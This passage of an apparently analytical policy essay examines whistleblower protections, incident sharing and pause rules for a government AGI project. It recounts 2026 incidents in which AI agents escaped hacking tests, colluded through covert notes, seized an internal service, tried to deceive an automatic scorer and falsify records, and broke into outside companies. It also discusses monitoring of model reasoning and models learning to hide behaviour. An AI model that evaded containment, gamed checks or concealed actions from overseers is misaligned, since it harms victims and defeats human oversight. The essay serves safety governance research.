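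If she works for a contractor, one statute protects her on defence contracts and another on most other federal contracts. Both cover reports to members of Congress, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office and some others, but neither gives her a new right to disclose secrets. The inspector general usually has up to 180 days to investigate a retaliation complaint. If the agency then denies her a remedy, she can sue the company before a jury, which government employees cannot do. The statutes do not apply if she learned of the fault while working for an intelligence agency, though some narrower protections have covered intelligence contractors since 2018. In California, SB 53 would do little to help her because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) illustrates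 that gap with the Nevada atomic tests.

An employee of an intelligence agency would use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 to report a safety concern to Congress. The Act does not protect her from retaliation; that protection came later, through a presidential directive in 2012 and a law in 2014. She takes an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, she can approach the committees herself, but she has to follow the agency head's security instructions. The definition of an urgent concern excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and her manager could describe a dispute over how safe a model must be as a policy disagreement.

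The 21-day limit failed in 2019. On 12 August an intelligence officer filed a complaint about Trump's telephone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found it credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back after the Justice Department advised that it did not qualify. The committees received it on 25 September, 44 days after it was filed and only after a public fight. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. With the same delay, the engineer's warning would reach the committees after the training run had started.

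### Losing a clearance

All three versions of the engineer can lose their jobs by losing their clearances, without anyone formally punishing them for speaking. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying a clearance to a labourer at a submarine base, who was then dismissed. Courts have since applied the rule to whistleblowers, so the board generally can't examine whether an agency revoked a clearance in retaliation. A contractor can truthfully say that it has no work for an employee who has lost her clearance.

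The 2014 law forbids retaliation through clearances and lets inspectors general review such cases, but it doesn't let a whistleblower take her case to court. While she waits for a review, she has no access to the model, so if the fault she reported is hard to reproduce, investigators lose the person best able to demonstrate it.

### Going public, and the case against it

People with access to the most sensitive programs usually sign a lifelong agreement to submit their writing for review before publishing it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he published without review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. A resignation post like Coxon's could therefore need official approval if it drew on the author's classified work.

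If the engineer published her test results, prosecutors could charge her under the Espionage Act of 1917, which allows up to ten years in prison for each count. The act has no public-interest defence, so a jury might never consider whether her warning was right. In 2018, Reality Winner, a contractor who gave reporters a secret report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems, was sentenced to five years and three months in prison.

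There are good reasons for some of this severity. A convincing public account of the fault could reveal what the model can do, how its safeguards fail and that the project may soon have to pause. A rival could then choose that moment to speed up or steal the weights. The engineer might also be mistaken, and nobody can withdraw a published secret. Even if each of 1,000 employees independently had only a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly publishing something damaging in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%.

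Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of National Security Agency files supports both sides of this argument. A House committee concluded that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Yet a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the bulk collection of telephone records he revealed went beyond what Congress had authorized, and internal oversight had not stopped it. The security argument against public disclosure is strong, but it is much weaker against reporting to a cleared inspector or a congressional committee. Project leaders who want fewer leaks have an interest in making those routes work.

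### A legal test made for familiar dangers

If the fault breaks no law, her best argument is usually that she reported "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", wording found in both the 1989 act and the contractor statutes. In 2008 a federal appeals court said that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how bad it would be. That case involved Teresa Chambers, a police chief who had told The Washington Post that staff shortages were making Washington's parks less safe. Harm that could happen only under speculative or improbable conditions does not count.

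Chambers eventually won, and it is easy to see how having too few police officers can endanger people. The engineer may think there is a 5% chance that the model has a dangerous hidden goal, without knowing when it would act on it. The possible harm is enormous, but her case looks weak on likelihood and timing. More evidence would help her in court, but getting it might take several more tests, and her manager controls the computers she would need to run them.

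Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The 1989 act already protects employees who are reasonably mistaken, but they must reasonably believe that a substantial and specific danger exists. Under the proposal, an employee would only need to reasonably believe that disclosure would reduce the risk. For example, she would qualify if a second examination would probably cut the risk from 5% to 2%. Many people with much weaker evidence would also qualify, which is tolerable if they disclose to a cleared panel but less so if they disclose to a newspaper.

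### How internal channels perform

In a 2010 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board, about a third of federal employees who had reported wrongdoing and thought they had been identified said they had experienced or been threatened with reprisals, about the same rate as in 1992. Retaliation may be no less common in companies. In a 2020 survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 79% of American employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. The two surveys used different questions, and both recorded what employees believed had happened to them.

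In the mid-2010s the Office of Special Counsel received roughly 1,500 to 2,000 disclosures a year and formally referred well under a tenth of them to agency heads. The agencies confirmed most of the referred disclosures at least in part.

Intelligence agencies have the worst figures on retaliation complaints. In 2018, the Daily Beast reported on an unpublished official review which found that six agencies had upheld only one of 190 complaints, and that case took 742 days. Many of the complaints may have been weak, but the agencies were judging their own conduct, and an engineer who knew how few complaints they upheld would reasonably expect to lose one.

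Even when a complaint succeeds, the remedy can come far too late. Chambers lost her job in 2004 and won it back in 2011. The Merit Systems Protection Board had too few members to decide appeals between January 2017 and March 2022, and about 3,800 cases piled up. These delays concern the whistleblower's career rather than the fault, but they affect w because colleagues see what happened to her before they decide whether to speak.

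### Channels for dissent

Some agencies let staff dispute a decision without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats can use it to send a message to senior officials, who must reply but need not change anything. On 13 July 2021, about two dozen diplomats used it to warn that Kabul could fall soon after American troops left and to urge a faster evacuation. The secretary of state read the cable. Kabul fell 33 days later, with thousands of people still waiting to leave.

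The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a more demanding procedure. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command and with expertise in the subject, examines the dispute, and the employee can appeal the decision. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The plant kept running during the review, which lasted more than a year and ended in September 2014 when the commission rejected his final appeal.

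Hastings-Woodhouse wants an AGI project to follow the nuclear model, with a channel that must resolve technical disputes, not just record them. Members of the internal audit team could form the panel, and contractors could use the channel too. A surrogate would argue the case so the employee could stay anonymous, because fear of retaliation has often kept people from using existing channels. She also recommends that Congress explicitly protect dissent channels, since the Office of Special Counsel considers it untested whether current law covers them.

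Anonymity would be hard to keep. LawAI expects that companies can often work out who used an internal channel, especially if few people have access to it. If only five people in a compartment know about a fault, reporting it through a surrogate does little to hide the source. A panel would also need a much shorter deadline than Peck's, and the disputed training run would have to wait for the panel's decision.

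For urgent dangers, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send warnings to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AGI version would send the engineer's warning to project leaders, auditors and the president at the same time, so her manager could not block it by failing to pass it on.

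She would also require reports at regular intervals, whenever a model's effective computing power grows by a set amount, and whenever it shows a listed capability. Staff would then have to report such results even if they were afraid to speak up. But a manager who can relabel a model's hidden goal as a measurement error can also leave it out of a quarterly report, so the auditors would need the raw test results as well.

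## Learning from accidents and near misses

A whistleblower can expose a fault before it does damage. If nobody does, an accident may expose it instead. Once someone has detected the accident, disclosed it and found its cause, other developers can search their own systems and records for the same fault, but they also have to change their methods. Shared reports can raise p, the chance of catching the fault in each safety cycle, and shorten c, the length of a cycle.

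Suppose three companies have the same fault, and each has a 0.3 chance of catching it in each cycle. Let d be the chance that one company's discovery leads another to repair its own system in the same cycle. Each company's chance of repair is then

1 − (1 − p)(1 − pd)²

| d | Chance of repair per cycle | Fault survives four cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 7% |
| 1 | 66% | 1% |

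If disclosure, a search by the other company and a successful repair each have an 80% chance of happening, d is about 0.5. The gain is smaller if the companies tend to miss the same faults. A single national project would have only one system to repair, but it would have no domestic company to learn from.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

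| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents begin leaving each other notes on a shared internal service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alarm leads responders to a hacking test, but on-call staff advise that it can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have gained control of the service, and takes it offline |
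| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

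When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had closed the flaws and informed law enforcement, but it did not know whose agents had attacked it or which model they used. Commercial AI models had refused to analyse the records of the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and advised others to have such a model ready.

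The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere and warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Neither could have made the connection so quickly without showing the other some of its evidence.

Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent the attack. One team had seen the agents' notes in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about them or understand their importance. Information can fail to reach the people who need it within a company, even without secrecy rules.

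OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, besides pausing some training, the company now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After one of the most severe alarms, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from the same attack.

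Anyone who tests AI agents can also learn from the attack, even without knowing how the agents broke in, by checking their own tests for impossible tasks. The hacking test contained 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the attack, 93% came from those 198. OpenAI is now training models to say when a task is broken and stop.

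### What outside investigators added

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at the company. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack.

Their work also improved the diagnosis. In its first statement, in July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models were trying to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents' effort went into understanding and fooling the automatic scorer. The agents could already produce the required answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI gave the same explanation in August. A developer who relied on the July statement might have focused on protecting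 the answers, which would do little about agents that are trying to deceive a scorer.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the warnings in May, and excluded its own response. It could remove non-public information, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public report, while the private version contained more than 100. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents they called "often-unreliable". They admitted that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of their judgement calls, but they stood by their conclusions.

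A commenter under the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, required by law if companies refuse. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wants much more access, so that investigators can run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for the origin of the behaviour. This could take weeks or months. Finding the origin matters because researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents.

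Outside investigators can create risks. At the end of August, METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had stolen a key to its account for publicly available models. METR believes nobody reached its most sensitive data. A government could reasonably cite such a case when deciding whom to let into a secret project, but METR's disclosure also lets other evaluators check for the same weakness.

### Whether one disclosure prompted the next

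Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the company began its review in response to OpenAI's admission two days earlier. Anthropic started the review on 23 July and stopped all hacking tests that day. By the next day, it had found that its models had broken into three organizations, in incidents going back to April. When it published the results on 30 July, it had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

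A public admission thus helped Anthropic find in two days what its own monitoring had missed for about three months. The fault differed from that of OpenAI, whose agents had broken out of a closed test environment. Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake and had been told they did not. In most of the runs, the models treated the real companies they found as part of the exercise.

Anthropic first checked 141,006 test runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that it later searched 481 million transcripts and found four cases in total. All four came from tests built by the same outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had urged other developers to do similar reviews.

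Meta's case became public on 5 and 6 August. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* relied on unnamed sources and, according to Fortune (2026), broke the news before Meta confirmed it. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that Meta blamed an error by Irregular. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular traced the incident to the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Anthropic's disclosure may therefore have helped Meta find its own case, but the timing and shared cause don't prove it. A leak to the press seems to have played a larger part in making the case public.

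Google's case gives even less support to the idea that one company's disclosure led to the next. Its Gemini models broke into three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular, and Google confirmed this only after press reports in September. Willison (2026) describes the break-ins as the first known breakout by Google's AI. It isn't clear when Google learned of them, so there is no good evidence that another company's disclosure prompted it to look.

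Irregular could perhaps have warned every affected client at once. But it declined to say whether there had been cases beyond those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the findings it later published contained nothing new, according to The Record. A supplier that works for several competitors may have promised each of them confidentiality. Commercial secrecy can therefore delay a repair elsewhere, much as state secrecy can.

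OpenAI's record after July is mixed too. It did not tell the Australian government that one of its agents had opened files from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, until weeks after it found out. Meta's first statement was "very brief and vague", according to Huo (2026) in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*.

People outside the AI companies also used the disclosures. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) appeared six days after OpenAI's admission, and hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed it. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, added Meta's case to its public database of AI incidents. Neither organization would have had much information if the attacks had remained secret.

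### Which incidents developers have to report

No federal law specifically requires AI developers to report incidents like these. In a 7 August letter about Meta's case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure duties and rules on containment during tests. The main reporting duties now come from states and the European Union.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
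|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay |

A voluntary European code of practice sets more exact reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

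California's definition could easily exclude near misses. Most of its categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the July attack is not known to have hurt anyone. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records of their work, but lawyers could argue about whether that was enough to qualify. The state will publish only anonymous summaries, so readers may learn that a type of accident is common but not how to prevent it.

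A deadline also does little until the developer understands what has happened. OpenAI went public a day after linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack, well within any of these limits. The more harmful delay came earlier, between the first warnings in May and the attack in July.

These state and European duties would not apply to a classified federal project, but the project's own rules could cover more near misses. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that staff report dangerous capabilities well before they become serious enough to require a pause. Other developers would learn from these reports only if officials released the lessons.

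### If a classified project had caused the accident

Suppose the July agents had belonged to a classified American project. The victim might have been Hugging Face or a foreign ministry.

| Step | Private victim | Foreign government as victim |
|---|---|---|
| The victim detects and discloses the attack | Possible, as in July | Detection is possible, but the victim may keep it secret |
| Developer and victim compare evidence | Probably only through an agency such as the FBI | Only through diplomats or intelligence services |
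| The developer admits responsibility | Unlikely within days | Less likely, unless silence risks retaliation |
| Outsiders investigate | Possible with clearances, but their findings may stay secret | Foreign investigators would almost certainly have no access |
| Other developers search their own systems | Possible if officials issue a warning | Possible if officials issue a warning |
| The project changes its methods | Possible | Possible |

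Governments can warn companies about a danger without publicly admitting their own part in it. For more than five years, the NSA reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows without telling the company. After learning that someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw, the agency reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw against computers whose owners had not installed the patch.

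If a state AI project's agents found a previously unknown software flaw, officials might want to use it before anyone repaired it. The American government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws or keep them for spying. OpenAI's agents discovered flaws of this kind in another company's software, and OpenAI reported one to the maker on 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face.

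A government may not admit causing harm when the victim is a foreign state. The United States and Israel have not officially accepted responsibility for Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to them. It damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and then spread to computers elsewhere. A company in Belarus discovered it in 2010, and outside researchers worked out its purpose from copies of the code. Researchers studying an attack by AI agents might have less to examine, because the model could remain in the project's data centre. Hugging Face could not identify the model behind an attack on it, despite having thousands of records of what the attackers did.

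To begin its search, Anthropic needed to know only that another company's models had escaped from a test and reached real systems. A state project could give the same kind of information in a short warning without revealing its model or naming the victim. Secrecy law would allow this, but officials would have to accept the embarrassment and judge that rivals would learn very little from the warning.

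### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could fly. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

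The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes identifying details, then sends out warnings and adds reports to a public database. If someone reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't fine them or suspend their licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

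The system has received about two million reports, which can reveal a hazard before anyone dies. They can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report and NASA does not verify every account. The AI equivalent would be a neutral body that accepted reports like OpenAI's 27 June report, made when agents had broken rules but had not yet attacked another company.

A government can use part of this method in secret. The American armed forces hold safety investigations after aircraft accidents and generally promise witnesses that their statements will not be used to punish them. Commanders can then share the lessons with other units that fly the same aircraft. A classified AI project could make a similar promise and share the lessons among its own teams, but outside developers would not learn about them.

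### Leningrad and Chernobyl

People often cite the Soviet reactor accident at Leningrad in November 1975 as a warning about secrecy. Operators were raising the power of an RBMK reactor, the type later used at Chernobyl, when part of the core overheated and a fuel channel broke. The accident released radioactive material, and the authorities did not tell the public. According to many accounts, its lessons never reached Chernobyl's operators.

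The evidence for that claim is only partly convincing. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers criticized the poor exchange of safety information among Soviet operators and between operators and designers. But at least one Chernobyl engineer, Vitaly Borets, later wrote that he was training at Leningrad during the accident there. So some people at Chernobyl knew about it, even if the plant's instructions did not reflect its lessons.

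The advisers described a clearer failure that began in 1983, when tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania showed that inserting an RBMK reactor's control rods could briefly increase its power instead of reducing it. The chief designer informed other plants and promised changes but did not make them. The plants did not adopt the precautions he recommended either. In April 1986, this flaw contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl. In the earlier formula, d can stay low even after a warning, because someone still has to act on it.

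Organizations can fail to share safety lessons even without secrecy. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the reactor's condition. An engineer at the reactor's designer urged the company to send clearer instructions to other plants, but it had not done so by 1979, when a similar sequence of events led to the Three Mile Island accident. American nuclear companies then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share lessons.

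Chernobyl also shows how evidence found abroad can force a government to admit an accident. Workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected unusual radiation on 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion, and the Soviet Union announced the accident that evening. An AI failure that stayed inside a secret data centre would produce no such evidence abroad.

### What the naval reactor program could teach

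The US Navy's reactor program is the best example of a secret organization that can learn. Its ships have operated reactors since the 1950s, for more than 7,000 reactor-years in total, and the program reports no reactor accidents. Outsiders can't check every detail of the record, but a serious release of radiation in a foreign port would have been hard to hide.

The program had unusual advantages. Admiral Hyman Rickover led it for more than 30 years and chose and questioned its officers himself. Commanders of nuclear ships wrote directly to him, and his representatives in laboratories and shipyards reported to him without going through local managers. A presidential order in 1982, which Congress later wrote into law, gave his successors eight-year terms and responsibility for the reactors from design to disposal. Civilian regulators also review new reactor designs, so the program does not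 rely only on its own experts.

Engineers in the naval reactor program could repeat what worked. One reactor design powered nearly 100 submarines, so a lesson from one ship applied directly to many others. Crews trained on working reactors on land, where mistakes were easier to control. The physics was well understood, and instruments showed when a reactor was behaving abnormally.

The Navy also learned from the loss of the submarine *Thresher*, a disaster outside the program's direct control. The submarine sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, probably after a leak and a reactor shutdown left it without enough power to surface. The Navy created SUBSAFE, a strict program for checking the parts that keep water out and allow a submarine to surface. Naval Reactors also developed a faster way to restart a reactor after a shutdown. The reactor's safety system may have contributed to the loss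 even though it worked as intended, so engineers had to examine the whole ship.

The American program's long tenures, direct reporting and standard designs are more likely explanations for this record than secrecy and state ownership. The Soviet navy had both secrecy and state ownership, and it suffered several fatal reactor accidents. In 1985 a submarine reactor exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok and killed ten people.

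An AI project could copy the direct reports and long terms fairly easily, but it would struggle to copy the standard design. Frontier developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may fail in ways the old one did not. The Navy also had no reason to make each reactor as powerful as possible, whereas an AGI project might exist to build more capable systems. To learn as the Navy did, the project would have to keep one model in use long enough to study its faults, while rivals kept building new ones.

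## Whether a state project could pause, and who would decide

Keeping one model in place while rivals build new ones is a decision to pause, and a state project is better placed to make it than competing companies are. When several companies compete, each chooses its own stopping point, and the company with the loosest one gains from the others' caution. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy allowed for this by letting the company lower its required safeguards if a less careful developer was outpacing it. A government that controlled all frontier development in the country could set one threshold for stopping, and no domestic rival could exploit the halt. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this a key advantage of a centralized project, though a foreign rival could still exploit the halt.

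### Rules for stopping

In 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a system that a government-led AI project might use to stop itself, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development. Nobody has tried the whole system, but she borrowed several of its parts from other dangerous industries.

Her plan sets a higher threshold for stopping than for reporting. One trigger for a report is growth in effective computing power, which counts better training methods as well as more chips. She found that OpenAI's rules called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective computing power grows about fifteenfold a year, as the RAND figures on training techniques imply, developers would reach those triggers roughly every three,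 six and eight months. Even the strictest trigger, a doubling, would therefore add little to the quarterly reports she also wants. It would matter more once AI systems did much of the research, because growth could speed up. If growth were ten times as fast, a doubling would come about every nine days.

The higher threshold needs good tests, which don't yet exist. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to test directly for abilities that could cause mass harm, such as leading an amateur through the whole process of making and using a biological weapon. She thinks the project should also pause if it becomes clear that nobody can develop reliable tests in time.

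Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run. Senior employees would take turns as the point of contact who carries out the order, and whoever was on duty would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power to stop the line when they suspect a fault. A spy or saboteur could also use this power, so Hastings-Woodhouse would require senior approval for any halt longer than an hour. She also considers a weaker version, in which staff could only request a pause, but that might be too slow if a model could escape control within hours.

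The president could also order an immediate halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis. For security, the data centres would have no outside connection, so no one could halt the work remotely. The president's order would go through the same point of contact. Both routes depend on one person being awake and willing to act. Having a second contact on duty would be an easy precaution.

Besides these emergency halts, each large model would have to pass four kinds of checkpoint:

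- before pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training
- after pre-training, before staff fine-tune the model
- before anyone uses the model inside the project, for research or other work
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. American reactor designers must similarly show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The project's board would set comparable limits for AI and would need a supermajority to let the model proceed.

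Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give this board binding authority over whether to train a larger model and how the project may use one internally. Its members would be civilians with technical knowledge of catastrophic risks and would have no say over military strategy or negotiations. Such people may be hard to find, since most of the 111 AI experts in a survey she cites had not heard of basic concepts in the field of catastrophic risk. The team that estimates the risk at each checkpoint would be separate from the auditors and make no decisions, so that people who want to proceed don't also produce the estimates.

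The board would also have to approve a plan for automated research that limits how much authority AI systems have and how much they speed up the work. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that if they made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. The limit on speed conflicts with Greenblatt's roadmap, which relies on large numbers of AI researchers to make use of a short pause. A project that obeyed the limit would complete fewer safety cycles per month, but would probably catch more of the sabotage or bad work in each.

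Her argument implies that the project would stop often. Nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and she accepts that following her rules would delay AGI until someone can. If the board found that the project could not safely continue for some time, the government would tell China that it had paused, ideally show it verifiable evidence of the danger, and seek a treaty. The government would be betting that the two countries face a trust dilemma, and the evidence might reveal how far ahead the American system was.

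### One alarm, from the first hour to the vote

Suppose a junior engineer notices at 3 a.m. on a Saturday that a new model, two weeks into fine-tuning, is trying to copy files out of its training environment. He calls the point of contact, who stops the run within minutes.

The system could have failed before that call if he had mistaken the log entry for a bug or had not wanted to wake a senior colleague. If the rule had been to stop first, the OpenAI staff who let a hacking test continue before the Hugging Face attack would have had to justify restarting it.

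By four o'clock he has sent a written justification to the audit and risk teams. He has only one log and no explanation, and if the model can recognize a test, a quick second run may show no problem. The teams now judge whether the threat is credible. If they decide it isn't, they can settle the matter themselves and the run resumes, possibly without the board hearing of it. A real warning is probably easiest to miss at this step. The project could reduce the danger by sending the board every dismissed alarm with its raw log.

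In this case the teams find it credible, and within a few more hours the board and a senior executive-branch official know about it. Safety researchers begin looking for the cause, which might take weeks to diagnose properly. They are under pressure to patch the model quickly, but Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a hasty patch can reinforce the behaviour it was meant to remove. A model that researchers punish for copying files may learn to copy them less visibly.

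The team then presents its safety case for resuming. Suppose the risk team estimates a 3% chance of losing control and the board's limit is 1%. The case should fail, but officials who want to resume the run can dispute the 3%, because nobody has an established method for forecasting AI catastrophes. They may also have a new intelligence report that China is catching up. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the analysts who write such reports from the people building the model, so that nobody exaggerates a rival's progress to justify going faster.

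The vote to resume needs a supermajority, so a divided board leaves the run stopped. She doesn't fix the size of the board. With five members who vote independently, the rule would work like this:

| What the board is voting on | Chance that each member votes to resume | Resumes if three votes are enough | Resumes if four are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model, little political pressure | 40% | 32% | 9% |
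| A dangerous model, heavy pressure | 70% | 84% | 53% |
| A safe model | 80% | 94% | 74% |

Requiring four of the board's five votes to resume, instead of three, greatly reduces the risk that a dangerous run resumes, as long as members can vote as they see fit. Under heavy pressure, the dangerous run still resumes more than half the time. The stricter rule also makes the board more likely to hold up a safe model by mistake while a foreign rival keeps working. Real members would also influence each other, and if one president had chosen all five for the same outlook, requiring a fourth vote would add much less protection.

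A dangerous run may resume even if every stage is fairly reliable. If the engineer, the contact, the reviewing teams, the board and the president each do the right thing nine times in ten, independently of the others, the run stays stopped only 59% of the time.

### Why a state might keep going

The president could influence whether a run resumes, even though Hastings-Woodhouse gives him power only to stop one. He would nominate the board's members and might be able to remove them. She thinks the closest analogy for her board may be the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose decisions bind the industry it oversees. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the commission's members, Christopher Hanson. Experts would be less likely to vote against resuming if they knew they could lose their seats for it.

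The project's purpose may matter more than its rules. Forethought's worry about a project founded to beat China applies especially after a safety alarm, when a president who paused the project would have to explain why he was letting China catch up. He could not easily show the public the evidence if it was secret, and if the pause worked, there would be no disaster to show why it had been needed.

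Money adds to this pressure. At the Apollo-scale budget that Berg and Ho considered, the project would spend as much as $81 billion during a four-month pause. It could use some of its chips for safety research in the meantime, but officials would still have to defend that sum to Congress without a more capable system to show for it. Managers whose promotions depend on progress would also have personal reasons to believe the lower risk estimate.

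The Manhattan Project's first purpose was to beat Germany to the bomb, but work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos once he learned that Germany had given up its attempt, but he was a rare exception. The comparison with an AGI project is imperfect, because the war with Japan had given the work a second purpose. But governments could easily find a second purpose for an AGI project too, in economic growth, cyber defence or staying ahead.

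There are also reasons to expect more restraint from a state. A president doesn't answer to investors and would be blamed personally if a government system caused a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher suggest that bureaucracy, civilian advisers, public input and cautious leaders might make a national project less inclined to race. Of these, only bureaucracy is likely to appear without anyone planning it.

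### How a project would notice that it was on the wrong course

An alarm about one model is easier to act on than evidence that the whole strategy is failing. Barnett and Scher ask what would make a national project recognize such a failure, and who would then have the authority to change course. They leave both as open research questions.

One possible warning sign is failure on an easier problem. If developers can't make a model resist jailbreaks, Barnett and Scher would take that as evidence that they will also fail to give it more complicated safety properties. By this standard, the warning sign is already present, since Anthropic said in June 2026 that it suspected no company could currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The inference could be wrong, because a jailbreak requires someone trying to break the model, and a model might have sound goals and still be easy to trick.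 Still, a project could write down in advance which failures would count against its strategy, which would make them harder to explain away later.

Other methods Barnett and Scher list for noticing problems include forecasting when dangerous abilities will appear, building deliberately misaligned models to study, and giving a model apparent chances to misbehave unobserved, all of which take time. They argue that noticing problems, like solving them, requires moving slowly, so a project in a hurry would tend to solve only the easiest ones. This is a serious problem for a plan to race first and pause once the danger is clear, because racing may prevent the project from noticing the danger.

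They also ask whether a project could aim at one specific strategic capability instead of superintelligence, which would give it a natural place to stop and let it keep its systems less intelligent. Their hardest question is about incentives. Abandoning the project's strategy in favour of an international halt might require the people in charge to give up power, and those people would probably be the ones deciding. Hastings-Woodhouse's board could refuse to let her project train the next model, but it would have no authority over what the government did afterwards.

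### What Washington said about slowing down

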